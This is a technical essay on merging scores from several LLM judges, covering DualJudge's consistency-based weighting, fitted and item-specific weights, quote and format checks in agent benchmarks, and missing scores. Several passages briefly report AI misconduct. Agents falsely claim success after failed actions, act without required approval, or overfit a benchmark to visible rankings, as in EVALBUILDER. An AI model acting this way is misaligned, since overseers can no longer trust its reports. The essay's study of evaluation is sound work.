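A small experiment with people supports the warning. In *Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares, 2009), graduate students ranked cars using AHP, and an algorithm then removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* reports that most of the 18 students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences any better. The result does not carry over directly to a model judging a mathematics answer, because people know their own preferences, while the model may lack the right criteria.

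### How the consistency ratio sets the weight

Once DualJudge has an acceptable matrix, it merges the two scores:

α = exp(−7 × CR)

final score = α × structured score + (1 − α) × direct score

This is the ordinary weighted average with a variable weight. Each rise of 0.01 in CR cuts α, the structured score's weight, by about 7%. For an answer with a structured score of 0.8 and a direct score of 0.6, the formula gives:

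| CR | Structured weight (α) | Direct weight | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

At a CR of 0, the direct score has no influence, so it is more a fallback for when the comparisons conflict than a second opinion. With only two criteria, it would never count, because there is only one comparison and so no possible conflict. The structured score always keeps at least 35% of the weight if the matrix is within the limit.

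The introduction to the DualJudge paper describes the merge as a simple average of the two scores, but the method section gives the adaptive formula. The two give the same result only when the CR is about 0.10. At a CR of 0, the answer above scores 0.70 with the simple average and 0.80 with the adaptive formula, so anyone reproducing the method would need to know which version produced the results.

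### Results on JudgeBench

The designers tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning, coding and academic subjects. Each pair has a known correct choice, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows the judges' accuracy when they scored on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Judge | Direct | Structured (fuzzy) | Merged | Change from direct (points) |
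|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.83% | 75.35% | 77.60% | +7.77 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.81% | 80.95% | 82.10% | +6.29 |
| qwen3.5-9b | 82.70% | 83.55% | 84.07% | +1.37 |
| qwen3.5-35b | 87.38% | 85.47% | 87.19% | −0.19 |

The merged result comes from fuzzy AHP for gpt-oss-20b and from ordinary AHP for qwen3.5-9b. For the other two judges, both variants give the same figure.

The gain for gpt-oss-20b is about 48 more correct choices, far too many to be chance. For qwen3.5-9b it is eight or nine, which could be chance. The strongest judge, qwen3.5-35b, made about one fewer correct choice. On the 1–5 scale it improved from 85.73% to 86.95%, but that is still lower than it achieved with plain direct scoring from 1 to 10.

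Most of the improvement in the weaker judges came from the structured score, not the merge. For gpt-oss-20b, switching from direct to structured scoring added 5.52 points, and merging the two added another 2.25. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.14 and 1.15. For qwen3.5-35b, the structured score was worse than the direct one, and merging recovered nearly all of the loss. That would help an evaluator who did not know in advance which score to trust, but it did not raise accuracy above that of direct scoring.

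The designers conclude that DualJudge helps weaker judges most, and suggest that strong models already weigh several criteria internally. The pattern is clear in the table, but the explanation is less certain because both weaker judges are gpt-oss models and both stronger ones are qwen3.5 models, so the difference could partly reflect the model family. Merging removed about 26% of each gpt-oss judge's errors, even though one started six points ahead of the other. It removed 8% of qwen3.5-9b's errors.

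"Weaker" here also means less accurate on this test, not smaller. The 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5 judge reached 82.70% with direct scoring alone, which is higher than the merged score of the much larger gpt-oss-120b. An evaluator who can choose the judge may improve accuracy more by picking a better one than by merging two scores from a worse one, and this avoids the extra calls.

The breakdown by subject is much less reliable, and its samples are too small to show which subjects benefit. DualJudge's reported gains are largest in coding, mathematics and physics, and smaller in history and law. On coding questions, gpt-oss-20b improved by 11.9 points, but this amounts to five more correct choices in one subset of 42 pairs. Each academic subject has only 11 pairs in each of the benchmark's two subsets, so a single answer moves the result by 9.1 points.

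### Consistency is not correctness

The formula assumes that a judge with consistent comparisons deserves more trust. This is partly reasonable, because a high CR is a warning sign that the judge's weights may be unreliable. Suppose a judge rates correctness as twice as important as completeness, completeness as three times as important as clarity, and clarity as more important than correctness. These comparisons contradict each other, so weights based on them would be close to arbitrary.

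A low CR is much weaker evidence. The earlier answer scored 0.9 for correctness, 0.7 for completeness and 0.5 for clarity. If a judge reversed every comparison, making clarity 6 times as important as correctness, the weights would become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the structured score would drop from 0.80 to 0.60. The comparisons would be as consistent as before, so the CR would still be 0 and α would still be 1. A judge that called all three criteria equally important would also have a CR of 0, and its structured score would be 0.70. The formula would give all three judges full weight, although their scores for the same answer range from 0.60 to 0.80.

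The CR also depends only on how the judge compares the criteria, not on whether it applies them properly. If the judge gives a wrong answer 0.9 for correctness, the structured score will be too high, and if the comparisons are perfectly consistent, the direct score will not correct it. The same problem arises if the criteria leave out something important, which the designers acknowledge may systematically bias the structured score.

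Justifying the formula would require evidence that the structured score is more accurate than the direct score when the CR is low, and that this advantage shrinks as the CR rises. Overall accuracy cannot show this. The experiments compare direct, structured and merged scores, but they do not test the adaptive merge against a fixed weight, so a plain average might have done as well. The designers also fixed the number 7 in the formula in advance, and say the best settings may differ between models and tasks. An evaluator with human labels could fit the weight to them instead.

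In *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM AHP* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), a model still scores each criterion, but the criteria's weights depend on how well those scores discriminate. This is measured by Jensen–Shannon distance, which shows how far apart two distributions are. The method bases the weights on data instead of the judge's opinion about importance. Its weakness is that a criterion can matter a great deal without separating most cases. If nearly every agent run avoids unauthorized payments, that criterion will do little to distinguish the runs, but a breach is still serious.

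The experiments also don't test the 0.15 limit. Every observed CR was within it, so the final gate never rejected a matrix. The results cannot show whether rejecting inconsistent matrices improves accuracy, or whether 0.15 is a better limit than Saaty's. They cover only cases where the structured score has between 35% and 100% of the weight.

### From answer pairs to agent runs

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, so only the order of their scores matters. If both answers share the same criteria comparisons, α is the same for each. In that case, when the structured and direct scores rank the answers the same way, the merged score does too. When they rank them differently and α is 0.70, the direct score determines the order only if its gap between the answers is more than 2.3 times the structured score's gap. At an α of 0.35, the direct score's gap only has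 to be a little over half the structured score's gap.

Accuracy on JudgeBench also does not reveal an offset in the scores, and an offset matters when an evaluator compares a single run's score with a pass mark. The designers say they have not yet verified DualJudge on single responses, and they tested only the gpt-oss and qwen3.5 model families.

With both methods, the judge sees only the run's record, so it could credit the agent with a booking that was never made. The structured score might still help by making the judge consider separately whether the agent finished the task, followed the user's limits and reported honestly, but JudgeBench doesn't test this.

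### When direct scoring is enough

DualJudge requires more computation than a single score because the judge has to carry out both evaluations. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since n criteria require n(n − 1)/2 of them, which is 3 for three criteria, 10 for five and 28 for eight. Using the same criteria for a whole category of questions can spread out some of this work, but the designers warn that the method may still be too slow for real-time use or very large datasets.

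The DualJudge paper recommends direct scoring when the judge is a strong model and the task is well defined. It suggests DualJudge for smaller models, unclear criteria and high-stakes evaluations, and the fuzzy variant when the task is complex or the judge's reliability is uncertain. The results support the advice about strong and weak judges but not the advice about high stakes, because the experiments did not vary the stakes and the most accurate judge gained little or nothing from the extra work. For an important decision, the evidence favors scoring directly with a stronger judge if one is available.

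For future work, the designers also propose having the judge give a direct score first and carry out the structured evaluation only if its confidence is low or the case is important. This would save most of the computation if few cases needed the second step, but it would miss answers that the judge scores wrongly with high confidence.

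## Choosing the weights from data

DualJudge uses a weighting formula fixed in advance. An evaluator who has some runs with known correct scores can instead measure each judge's errors and calculate the weights from them. The calculation for two judges is short and helps explain the results of fitting weights to larger panels.

### The best weight for two judges

Suppose that neither judge has an offset, so each judge's errors average zero over many runs. Let s1 be the standard deviation of the primary judge's errors, which is roughly their typical size, and s2 the same for the secondary judge. Let r be the correlation between the two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the primary judge has weight w, the mean squared error of the weighted average is

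E² = w²s1² + (1 − w)²s2² + 2w(1 − w) × r × s1 × s2

The terms with s1² and s2² come from each judge's own errors, which count for less because each judge has only part of the weight. The last term is the overlap, which grows as the judges make more of the same mistakes. Setting the slope of E² to zero and solving for w gives the weight with the smallest error:

w* = (s2² − r × s1 × s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r × s1 × s2)

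Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, the primary judge's errors have a size of 0.10, the secondary's have a size of 0.20, and r is 0.3. Then

w* = (0.040 − 0.006) / (0.010 + 0.040 − 0.012) = 0.034 / 0.038 = 0.89

With this weight, the merged score has a typical error of 0.098, barely better than the primary judge's 0.100. With equal weights the error is 0.124, which is worse than using the primary judge alone. The exact weight matters little near the best value. Any weight from 0.79 to 1 does at least as well as the primary judge alone.

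The table keeps the same error sizes and changes only the correlation.

| Error correlation (r) | Best primary weight | Error at that weight | Error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.089 | 0.112 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.098 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 0.096 | 0.140 |

The secondary judge's best weight falls to zero when r reaches s1/s2, which is 0.5 here. Above that point the weight is negative, so a higher secondary score lowers the merged score. This can improve accuracy in theory, because the secondary score then mainly measures the error that both judges share. An evaluator would still normally set the weight to zero and use the primary judge alone, because a negative weight would reward agents for getting low scores from the secondary judge, and a poor estimate of r could make the merged score less accurate.

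If the judges are equally accurate, equal weights are best however correlated their errors are. The merged error is then s × √((1 + r)/2), where s is the error of either judge and r is the correlation between their errors. If s is 0.10, averaging reduces the error to 0.071 when r is 0, but only to 0.087 when r is 0.5.

### How far judges' errors overlap

Some published comparisons include enough figures for a rough estimate of r. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small judges agreed more closely with each other than with people. Removing the part of each judge's scores that follows the human ratings lowers the correlation between the judges only from 0.53 to about 0.48. If 0.48 were the error correlation of two equally accurate judges, averaging their scores would reduce the typical error by 14%. Adding more such judges could reduce it by at most 31%, because the error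 they share doesn't average out. The true error correlation may be lower, since human raters also miss things, and the judges may have agreed on real differences in quality that the people overlooked.

The 14 judges that Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tested on programming feedback also mostly caught and missed the same faults. If the judges had been independent and each had caught 25% of the invalid feedback, a majority of at least eight would have caught any given invalid piece only about 1% of the time. The majority vote actually caught 19.2%, a gap too large to be explained by the few judges that did better than 25%.

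Both examples involve written work. The agent evidence supports the same conclusion but measures something slightly different. OSReward found leniency in every model family. An evaluator can subtract this shared offset, but not errors that vary from run to run.

### One set of weights for each task

Instead of using a formula, evaluators can test many weights against human labels, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *Fin-RATE*. Their benchmark covers answers to questions about US company filings, not agent evaluation. Its three tasks ask about a single passage, comparisons between companies, and changes at one company over several years.

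Three judges label each answer as a failure, incorrect, partial or correct, which count as 0, 1, 3 and 5. The benchmark takes a weighted average of these numbers and converts it back into a label, with 2 or 3 meaning partial and 4 or 5 meaning correct. Jiang and colleagues tried combinations of weights in steps of 0.02 and kept the one whose labels best matched human labels on each task.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 | Merged agreement |
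|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single passage | 84.29 (weight 0.70) | 84.10 (0.10) | 79.57 (0.20) | 88.82 |
| Company comparison | 82.99 (0.14) | 84.34 (0.12) | 90.22 (0.74) | 90.41 |
| Change over time | 81.35 (0.14) | 84.67 (0.12) | 90.07 (0.74) | 90.46 |

On single passages, where the judges are similarly accurate, merging adds 4.5 points to the best judge's agreement with people. On the other two tasks, GPT-5 is clearly the best judge, and merging adds only 0.2 and 0.4 points. If agreement means the share of answers with matching labels, those gains amount to about three and six answers out of 1,500. They could easily disappear on new answers, because the paper reports agreement on the same labels it used to choose the weights. The paper also gives no figure for a plain mean, so we don't know how much fitting the weights helps, even on single passages.

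The individual weights are hard to interpret. Qwen is almost as accurate as DeepSeek on single passages but gets a seventh of DeepSeek's weight, and less weight than GPT-5, which is weaker. Qwen may be making the same mistakes as DeepSeek, which would lead the formula to give it little weight. But many different weights produce the same results, because the benchmark converts the merged score back into one of four labels.

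If merged scores round to the nearest whole number and GPT-5 has a weight of 0.74, the conversion also lets the other two judges raise GPT-5's label but never lower it, whatever the combination of labels. They can therefore undo a false rejection by GPT-5 but not a false acceptance. When GPT-5 marks an answer correct, it contributes 0.74 × 5 = 3.7 points, which rounds to 4, so the answer stays correct even if both other judges call it a failure. If GPT-5 marks an answer partial and the others both mark it correct, the merged score is 0.74 × 3 + 0.26 × 5 = 3.52, which also rounds to 4, and the answer becomes correct.

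*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that is closer to the formula. Six small models scored summaries, conversations, explanations and translations. One of the comparison methods measures the judges' errors on labeled data, then gives less weight to judges whose errors are large or overlap with others'. Over ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, the average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.341 with these weights and 0.304 with equal weights.

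The best single judge in each combination also averaged 0.341. That is a demanding comparison, because an evaluator would not know in advance which judge would be best. Still, the tie fits the two-judge example, where good weights mostly kept weaker judges from making the combined scores worse.

Fitted weights do not always beat a plain mean. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to find the combination of ten judges' scores that best predicted human scores. They tested it on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, and scored the results with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

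| Work and quality judged | Plain mean | Regression weights | Jury-on-Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: completeness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Summaries: support in the source | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Document answers: completeness | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Document answers: support in the source | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Document answers: relevance | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

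Regression beat the plain mean in four of the six tests, but by more than 0.02 in only one. It did worse in the other two, scoring 0.34 against the mean's 0.38 on the completeness of document answers.

### Weights that change with the item

A fixed weight treats a judge as equally reliable on every item. Li and colleagues' method, Jury-on-Demand, instead predicts each judge's reliability for each text. For every judge, it trains a classifier made of many small decision trees. The classifier uses features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic, to predict the probability that the judge's score will match the human score, exactly or within a set tolerance. The system then picks the judges with the highest predictions and weights them in proportion to those predictions. If it picks two judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38.

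This can help when answers vary in length. All the judges that Li and colleagues examined were worse at checking whether the source documents supported longer answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got much worse. It gave full marks to many long answers that contained unsupported claims, so the system picked it least often for long answers and relied more on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Li and colleagues write that Jury-on-Demand beats every alternative in all six tests, but their detailed results support this only for document answers, not for summaries. Jury-on-Demand scored 0.54 on whether the source supported a summary, while the plain mean scored 0.55. On the relevance of summaries, it tied with weights based on each judge's correlation with human ratings.

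The largest gain, from 0.38 to 0.50 on completeness, also comes from artificial labels. Human scores for completeness were scarce, so Li and colleagues removed sentences from reference answers and gave the shortened versions lower scores. Answer length is an input to the classifiers, so they may have partly learned to recognize cut text. The gain on source support, from 0.58 to 0.68, is better evidence for the method because removing sentences cannot explain it.

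The reliability predictions are only moderately good. In the two tests with published figures, they separated a judge's good scores from its bad ones with an accuracy between 0.61 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Correcting each judge's offset first did not reliably help. It raised the result from 0.67 to 0.69 in one test and lowered it from 0.49 to 0.46 in another.

JudgeMoE also changes the weights from item to item, but it looks at how certain each judge is. A model that scores an answer assigns a probability to every possible score, and evaluators usually keep only the most likely one. JudgeMoE keeps all the probabilities. A small neural network reads them and sets each judge's weight for that item. With two judges, A and B, the merged probability of score k is proportional to

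pA(k)^w × pB(k)^(1 − w)

This is a weighted geometric mean. JudgeMoE also sharpens the result slightly, which the example below leaves out. Suppose judge A gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to scores of 3, 4 and 5, and judge B gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Averaging their most likely scores, 4 and 3, gives 3.5. Merging the probabilities with equal weights gives an expected score of 3.93, because judge A puts most of its probability on 4 while judge B's is more spread out.

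That helps only if the more certain judge is more often right. The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme confidence, because a judge that assigns almost no probability to the correct score can rule it out for the whole panel unless that judge's weight is very small.

JudgeMoE's average Spearman correlation over the original ten combinations was 0.383, clearly better than the 0.304 for equal weights. The best single judge and fixed weights both scored 0.341, and JudgeMoE's lead over them was small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues then added six combinations without changing the method. Over all 16, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge by an average of 0.039 and did better in 12. This is fairly good evidence of a gain, although some combinations use the same dataset with a different rating scale, so they are not independent tests.

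### Weights learned without human labels

Some methods estimate reliability from the judges' scores alone. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, adapts a model from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of students and the properties of questions from the same answers. AGORA assumes that every item has a hidden quality θ, and that the probability of a judge giving it a score of at least k is

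P(score ≥ k) = σ(α × θ − βk)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Each judge has its own thresholds βk, which describe how strict it is, and its own sensitivity α, which describes how sharply its scores respond to quality. A strict judge and a lenient one can therefore give an item different scores while agreeing about its quality. A judge's influence is roughly proportional to α², so a judge half as sensitive as another has about a quarter of the influence.

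Ahn tested five judges on 1,600 news summaries, 360 dialogue responses and 19,725 translations. AGORA raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.521 to 0.556 on the summaries, from 0.672 to 0.705 on the dialogues and from 0.416 to 0.426 on the translations. It kept most of its advantage on samples of 50 items, scoring 0.550 on 50 summaries against 0.526 for the plain mean. An older method, Dawid–Skene, matched AGORA on all 1,600 summaries but fell to 0.529 on 50. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene estimates a 25-entry table of errors for each judge, whereas AGORA needs only five numbers per judge.

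AGORA's gains depend on judges varying widely in quality, and its main benefit is protection against bad judges that the evaluator has not identified. When Ahn picked panels of five at random from 14 models, AGORA's average gain over the plain mean was never more than 0.01. When he added up to eight fake judges that gave random scores, the plain mean's performance on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed above 0.54.

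This approach cannot work properly with just one primary and one secondary judge. In a simplified version of the model where the judges' errors are independent, the correlation between two judges is the product of their correlations with true quality. Suppose judges A, B and C have correlations with quality of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Then A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.27, and B and C at 0.24. An evaluator who has only those three figures can recover A's correlation with quality, because its square is 0.72 × 0.27 / 0.24 = 0.81. With only A and B, the evaluator has one figure, 0.72, which is equally consistent with either judge being the better one.

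The same problem affects Ahn's proposed warning statistic, which measures how much the judges differ in their average agreement with the rest of the panel. AGORA's gains tend to be larger when this statistic is high. With two judges, it is always zero because each judge agrees with the other to the same degree.

Larger panels have a different weakness, because judges that share a bias also agree with one another. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that in a simple case, no amount of scoring data can show whether judges are agreeing about quality or about an irrelevant attribute, such as length. In this case, every judge responds to both quality and length, and the two vary equally across answers. Swapping their effects would then produce exactly the same pattern of scores.

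VoirDire measures judges' biases by editing answers. It changes an answer's formatting, length or position while trying to leave its quality unchanged, then has the same judges score both versions. Any consistent change in a judge's score indicates a bias. Suppose adding headings raises the primary judge's score by 0.20 and the secondary judge's by 0.02. The merged score rises by 0.11 with equal weights, but by only 0.056 if the primary judge's weight is 0.2.

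Minimizing this sensitivity alone would favor a judge that gave every answer the same score. VoirDire therefore chooses the weights that maximize a ratio:

variation of merged scores across answers / (sensitivity to the edits + a penalty on large weights)

Before doing this, it also reduces the patterns in the scores that respond most to the edits.

Shin and Sala tested panels of 11 or 20 small models on 12 datasets, and VoirDire did better than every other merging method on 11 of them. Its mean absolute error was lower than that of a plain average by 53% on Yelp reviews, 7% on news summaries and 3% on the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On pairs of chatbot answers, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 64.6%.

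The method could be useful for scoring agents, where judges typically err by giving credit for success that is only claimed. An evaluator could add a confident statement of success to the final message of failed runs, leave the actions unchanged, and see which judge's score rises more. Unlike AGORA, this method can distinguish between two judges. However, it finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for. If the edit raises both scores equally, no weights that sum to 1 will remove the effect.

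### Searching for weights with very little data

Trying out weights takes little work, so an evaluator can test many combinations on a small set of results. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded an AI agent doing this. They asked agents to build a short, inexpensive benchmark that would rank models in the same order as SWE-bench Verified, a large test of software repair. The agents could see the reference scores of seven models but not those of three others.

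One agent, running on GLM-5.2, merged the results of automated tests, an LLM judge's score and a check of the code's structure. It tried seven sets of weights and chose 55%, 20% and 25%, respectively, which put 75% of model pairs in the right order. The other six sets scored between 60% and 75%. The reported percentages imply that the seven models gave only 20 usable pairs, so the highest and lowest scores differ by just three pairs.

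The agent then noticed that its judge had given full marks to an answer that failed the automated tests. It added MiniMax-M3 as a second judge, averaged the two judges' scores, and searched for weights again. The new weights still ordered 75% of pairs correctly, and the Pearson correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.577 to 0.604. Using the second judge alone gave a higher correlation but ordered only 65% of pairs correctly, so the agent kept the average.

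The choice between one judge and two therefore depended on two pairs of models, and one measure of success favored one judge while the other favored two. Both judges were also among the seven models they helped rank, which adds a risk that they favored models from their own families.

When Zhu and colleagues tested the finished benchmark with new answers, it ordered 57% of all model pairs correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 55% of pairs among the seven visible models. The agent had changed other parts of the benchmark after choosing the weights, so the weights may not have caused the poor result. Still, it shows that a good score on a few visible models can be unreliable. In another run, an agent selected tasks that matched the visible ranking and scored 90% on those models, but the score fell to 55% with new answers from the same models.

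### How many labels, and when a plain mean is safer

The published tests used very different amounts of labeled data. The figures below are what the researchers used, not the minimum each method needs.

| Source | Labeled data for setting the weights | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,500 answers per task | 3 |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,300 to 7,400 items for each quality judged | 10 |
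| Liu and colleagues | Part of each dataset; datasets range from 151 to about 150,000 items | 6 |
| Ahn | None; tested on as few as 50 unlabeled items | 5 to 14 |
| Shin and Sala | None for the edited pairs; a labeled validation set for choosing edits and two settings | 11 or 20 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reference scores of 7 models | 1, then 2, plus automated checks |

Suppose an evaluator has 50 labeled runs and finds that the secondary judge's errors are twice as large as the primary's, with a correlation of 0.3. By a rough calculation that assumes the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the 95% range for the correlation is 0.02 to 0.53. Even if the estimated error sizes are exactly right, the best primary weight could be anywhere from 0.80 to just over 1, so the evaluator cannot tell from this sample whether to give the secondary judge a fifth of the weight or none. With 500 runs, the range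 for the primary weight narrows to between 0.86 and 0.93.

Fifty runs are enough to rule out equal weights here. The true ratio of the secondary judge's error size to the primary's is probably between 1.5 and 2.6. Equal weights beat the primary judge alone only if that ratio is below 1.46 when the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, or below 1.30 when the correlation is 0.5. SLS-Bench's calibration set was unrepresentative, but it implies a ratio of about 1.95 if every wrong label was one step off, which is above both limits.

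A plain mean works well when the judges are about equally accurate. If the secondary judge's errors are 25% larger than the primary's and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the best primary weight is 0.66, but using 0.5 increases the error by only 3%. An evaluator cannot reliably detect a difference that small with fifty labeled runs, so fitting the weight would mostly add noise. With so few labels, it is better to compare two or three simple options, such as the primary judge alone, equal weights and an 80/20 split, than to search through dozens of combinations. Weights chosen by a wider search need to be tested on runs that were not used in the search.

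Without labels, a plain mean of two judges is reasonable unless there is strong reason to think one is much better. For a larger panel of unknown quality, AGORA offers some protection against bad judges, but choosing a good judge can matter more than weighting a mixed panel. The strongest of Ahn's 14 models, gemma-4-31B, reached 0.566 on the summaries by itself, while AGORA's main panel of five, which did not include gemma, reached 0.556. A panel of the five best judges did better than gemma alone, but Ahn needed human labels to pick those five.

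Fitted weights sometimes transfer to new data. When Li and colleagues held out each of seven datasets in turn and tested Jury-on-Demand on it, the method beat a fixed jury on six and scored 0.63 against 0.68 on the seventh. Jiang and colleagues' weights would probably transfer less well, since DeepSeek's best weight was 0.70 on one task and 0.14 on another in the same benchmark. An evaluator who uses fitted weights on a different task or a new version of the agent needs at least a small set of new labels to check them.

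## Which scores are counted: evidence checks, missing scores and excluded judges

A weighted average needs a usable score from every judge, but a judge may cite made-up evidence, return broken output, skip an item, or come from the same company as the agent. Designers therefore set rules for which scores count, and these rules can change a result as much as the weights do.

### Checking a judge's quotes

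Proactivity-Gym tests assistants that start useful work before the user asks, such as preparing a flight rebooking overnight. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 23 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. Each combination went through 10 scenarios of 7 to 10 simulated days, with three types of user and three repeats, for 90 runs per combination and 2,070 in total.

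Two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, read the same record with the same prompt, and the benchmark averages their scores equally. It hides the names of the agent's model and harness. The judges contribute to three metrics:

- Task capability: the quality of the work. Programs check up to three components, such as whether the agent retrieved the records it needed. The judges score two more: semantics (is the work correct and supported?) and completion (is it complete and usable?).
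- Temporal allocation: whether the agent took up the urgent task and explicitly put off the competing one. A run passes only if it did both.
- Judged trust: how far the user would trust the agent, from 1 to 5, averaged over five qualities such as reliability.

For the first two metrics, a judge has to support any credit it gives with short word-for-word quotes and the IDs of the calls they come from. The benchmark accepts the score only after checking that those calls and quotes appear in the trajectory. This check tests facts as well as format, because a judge that credits the agent with a document it never wrote will struggle to find a genuine quote for it.

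The check cannot show whether a genuine quote justifies the score. If an agent writes "I've moved your appointment" after the calendar update failed, a judge can quote that sentence accurately and give full marks, and the quote will still pass the check. Catching the mistake requires reading the calendar's response as well.

The check also doesn't catch undeserved zeros. The task-capability prompt requires quotes only for scores above zero, so a judge that overlooks good work can give it a zero without citing anything. Exempting zeros is understandable, because a judge can't quote something that isn't there, and undeserved credit is the more common error. Judged trust has no quote check, only a request for reasons based on the log.

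### Similar rankings, different scores

The two judges' scores rise and fall together, but their levels differ considerably.

| Measure | Qwen mean | Gemini mean | Mean absolute difference | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics (0–1) | 0.427 | 0.597 | 0.170 | 0.918 |
| Completion (0–1) | 0.179 | 0.345 | 0.166 | 0.892 |
| Judged trust (1–5) | 3.335 | 3.201 | 0.324 | 0.894 |

Gemini's mean completion score is almost twice Qwen's. The mean absolute difference between the judges' scores equals the difference between their means, so Gemini scored practically every run at least as high as Qwen did. The same is true of semantics. On trust, Gemini scored slightly lower on average, but each judge scored some runs higher than the other did.

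On temporal allocation, the judges gave the same verdict on 89.7% of runs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.44 because most runs failed. The Qwen judge passed 12.5% of runs and the Gemini judge 7.9%. These figures imply that both judges passed only about 5% of runs, roughly a third of those that at least one judge passed. The average counts a split verdict as half a pass, so one split verdict and 89 failures would give 0.56%, the smallest Qwen agent's score under one harness.

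Much of this disagreement cancels out when Oh and colleagues average each configuration's scores over 90 runs. The correlation between the judges is then 0.993 for task capability, 0.950 for temporal allocation and 0.980 for trust. The agents also vary widely in ability, with task capability scores from 14 to 67 out of 100, which makes them easier to rank. The 0.993 is further inflated because task capability includes the program-checked components, which are identical whichever judge is used.

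The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the scores. If all five components apply to a task, using Gemini alone instead of Qwen alone raises task capability by about 6.7 points out of 100. This difference does little harm when both judges score every agent, but it would matter if they scored different agents, because Claude Opus 5's results under its two harnesses are only 4.6 points apart.

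These judges can also agree and both be wrong. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average trust rating of 4.25 out of 5, although it chose the user's preferred degree of independence on only 52.4% of tasks. In a separate study, 30 people read logs in which an agent's work was always correct. When an agent that had respected the user's preference stopped doing so, for example by acting without the approval it needed, their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the people rated a few controlled scenarios rather than the benchmark runs. Still, the judges probably penalize agents too little for ignoring the user's preference.

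### Checking the format

M3-Bench has a simpler output gate. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, tested agents on 24 games in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Programs score the agents' actions, while Claude Opus 4.5 judges their stated reasons and their messages. The judge scores each record five times, and a validator checks each output:

1. It must be valid JSON, a standard format that programs can read.
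2. It must contain all the required keys, which are the names of the fields.
3. Its numbers must be between 0 and 1.
4. Its labels must come from the permitted list.

If an output fails, the judge gets feedback from the validator and up to two more attempts. The final score is the median of the five runs, and the final label is the one given in most runs.

The validator rejects an 8 from a judge that uses a ten-point scale, but it accepts a 0.8 for a message that deserves 0.3, because both numbers are allowed. Judges are also prompted to quote evidence word for word, but the four checks do not compare the quotes with the source, so an invented quote could pass here and fail in Proactivity-Gym.

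The median limits the effect of an occasional stray result. If the five scores are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the mean is 0.6 but the median is 0.7. The median does not correct errors that recur across runs. Because M3-Bench sets sampling randomness to zero, the five runs will often be nearly identical, so much of the benefit of repeating them may be having spares when an output is unusable.

If fewer than three of the five runs are valid, M3-Bench flags the record as unreliable but still includes its score, so the overall result may depend partly on scores from only one or two valid runs. When an agent gives no reason for its move, the judge must return zero on every scale, including intent to deceive. That agent can therefore get the same deception score as one that gives an honest explanation, and only a separate "uncertain" field distinguishes them.

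### When one judge's score is missing

When a judge has used up its retries, the evaluator usually handles the missing score by raising the remaining judge's weight to 1. This can change the result even though the agent did the same thing.

In the earlier example, the primary judge scores 0.10 too high, the secondary scores 0.05 too low, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A run that deserves 0.60 gets 0.70 and 0.55, which merge to 0.655. If the primary judge's output is unreadable and the secondary gets all the weight, the score falls to 0.55, and the run fails a pass mark of 0.6 that it would otherwise have met.

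The drop is the missing judge's weight times the gap between the judges, or 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. If the stricter secondary judge had been missing instead, the score would have risen by 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. The judges' offsets partly cancel only when both are present.

An evaluator could handle the missing primary score in several ways:

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 0.165 |
| Give the secondary judge all the weight | 0.55 |
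| Estimate it as the secondary score plus the usual gap of 0.15 | 0.655 |
| Leave the run out | No score |

Estimating the missing score works perfectly here because the example assumes a constant gap between the judges. In Proactivity-Gym, the method would be more reasonable for completion, where Gemini almost always scores higher, than for trust, where the higher-scoring judge varies. The estimate still cannot account for what the missing judge might have noticed in that particular run.

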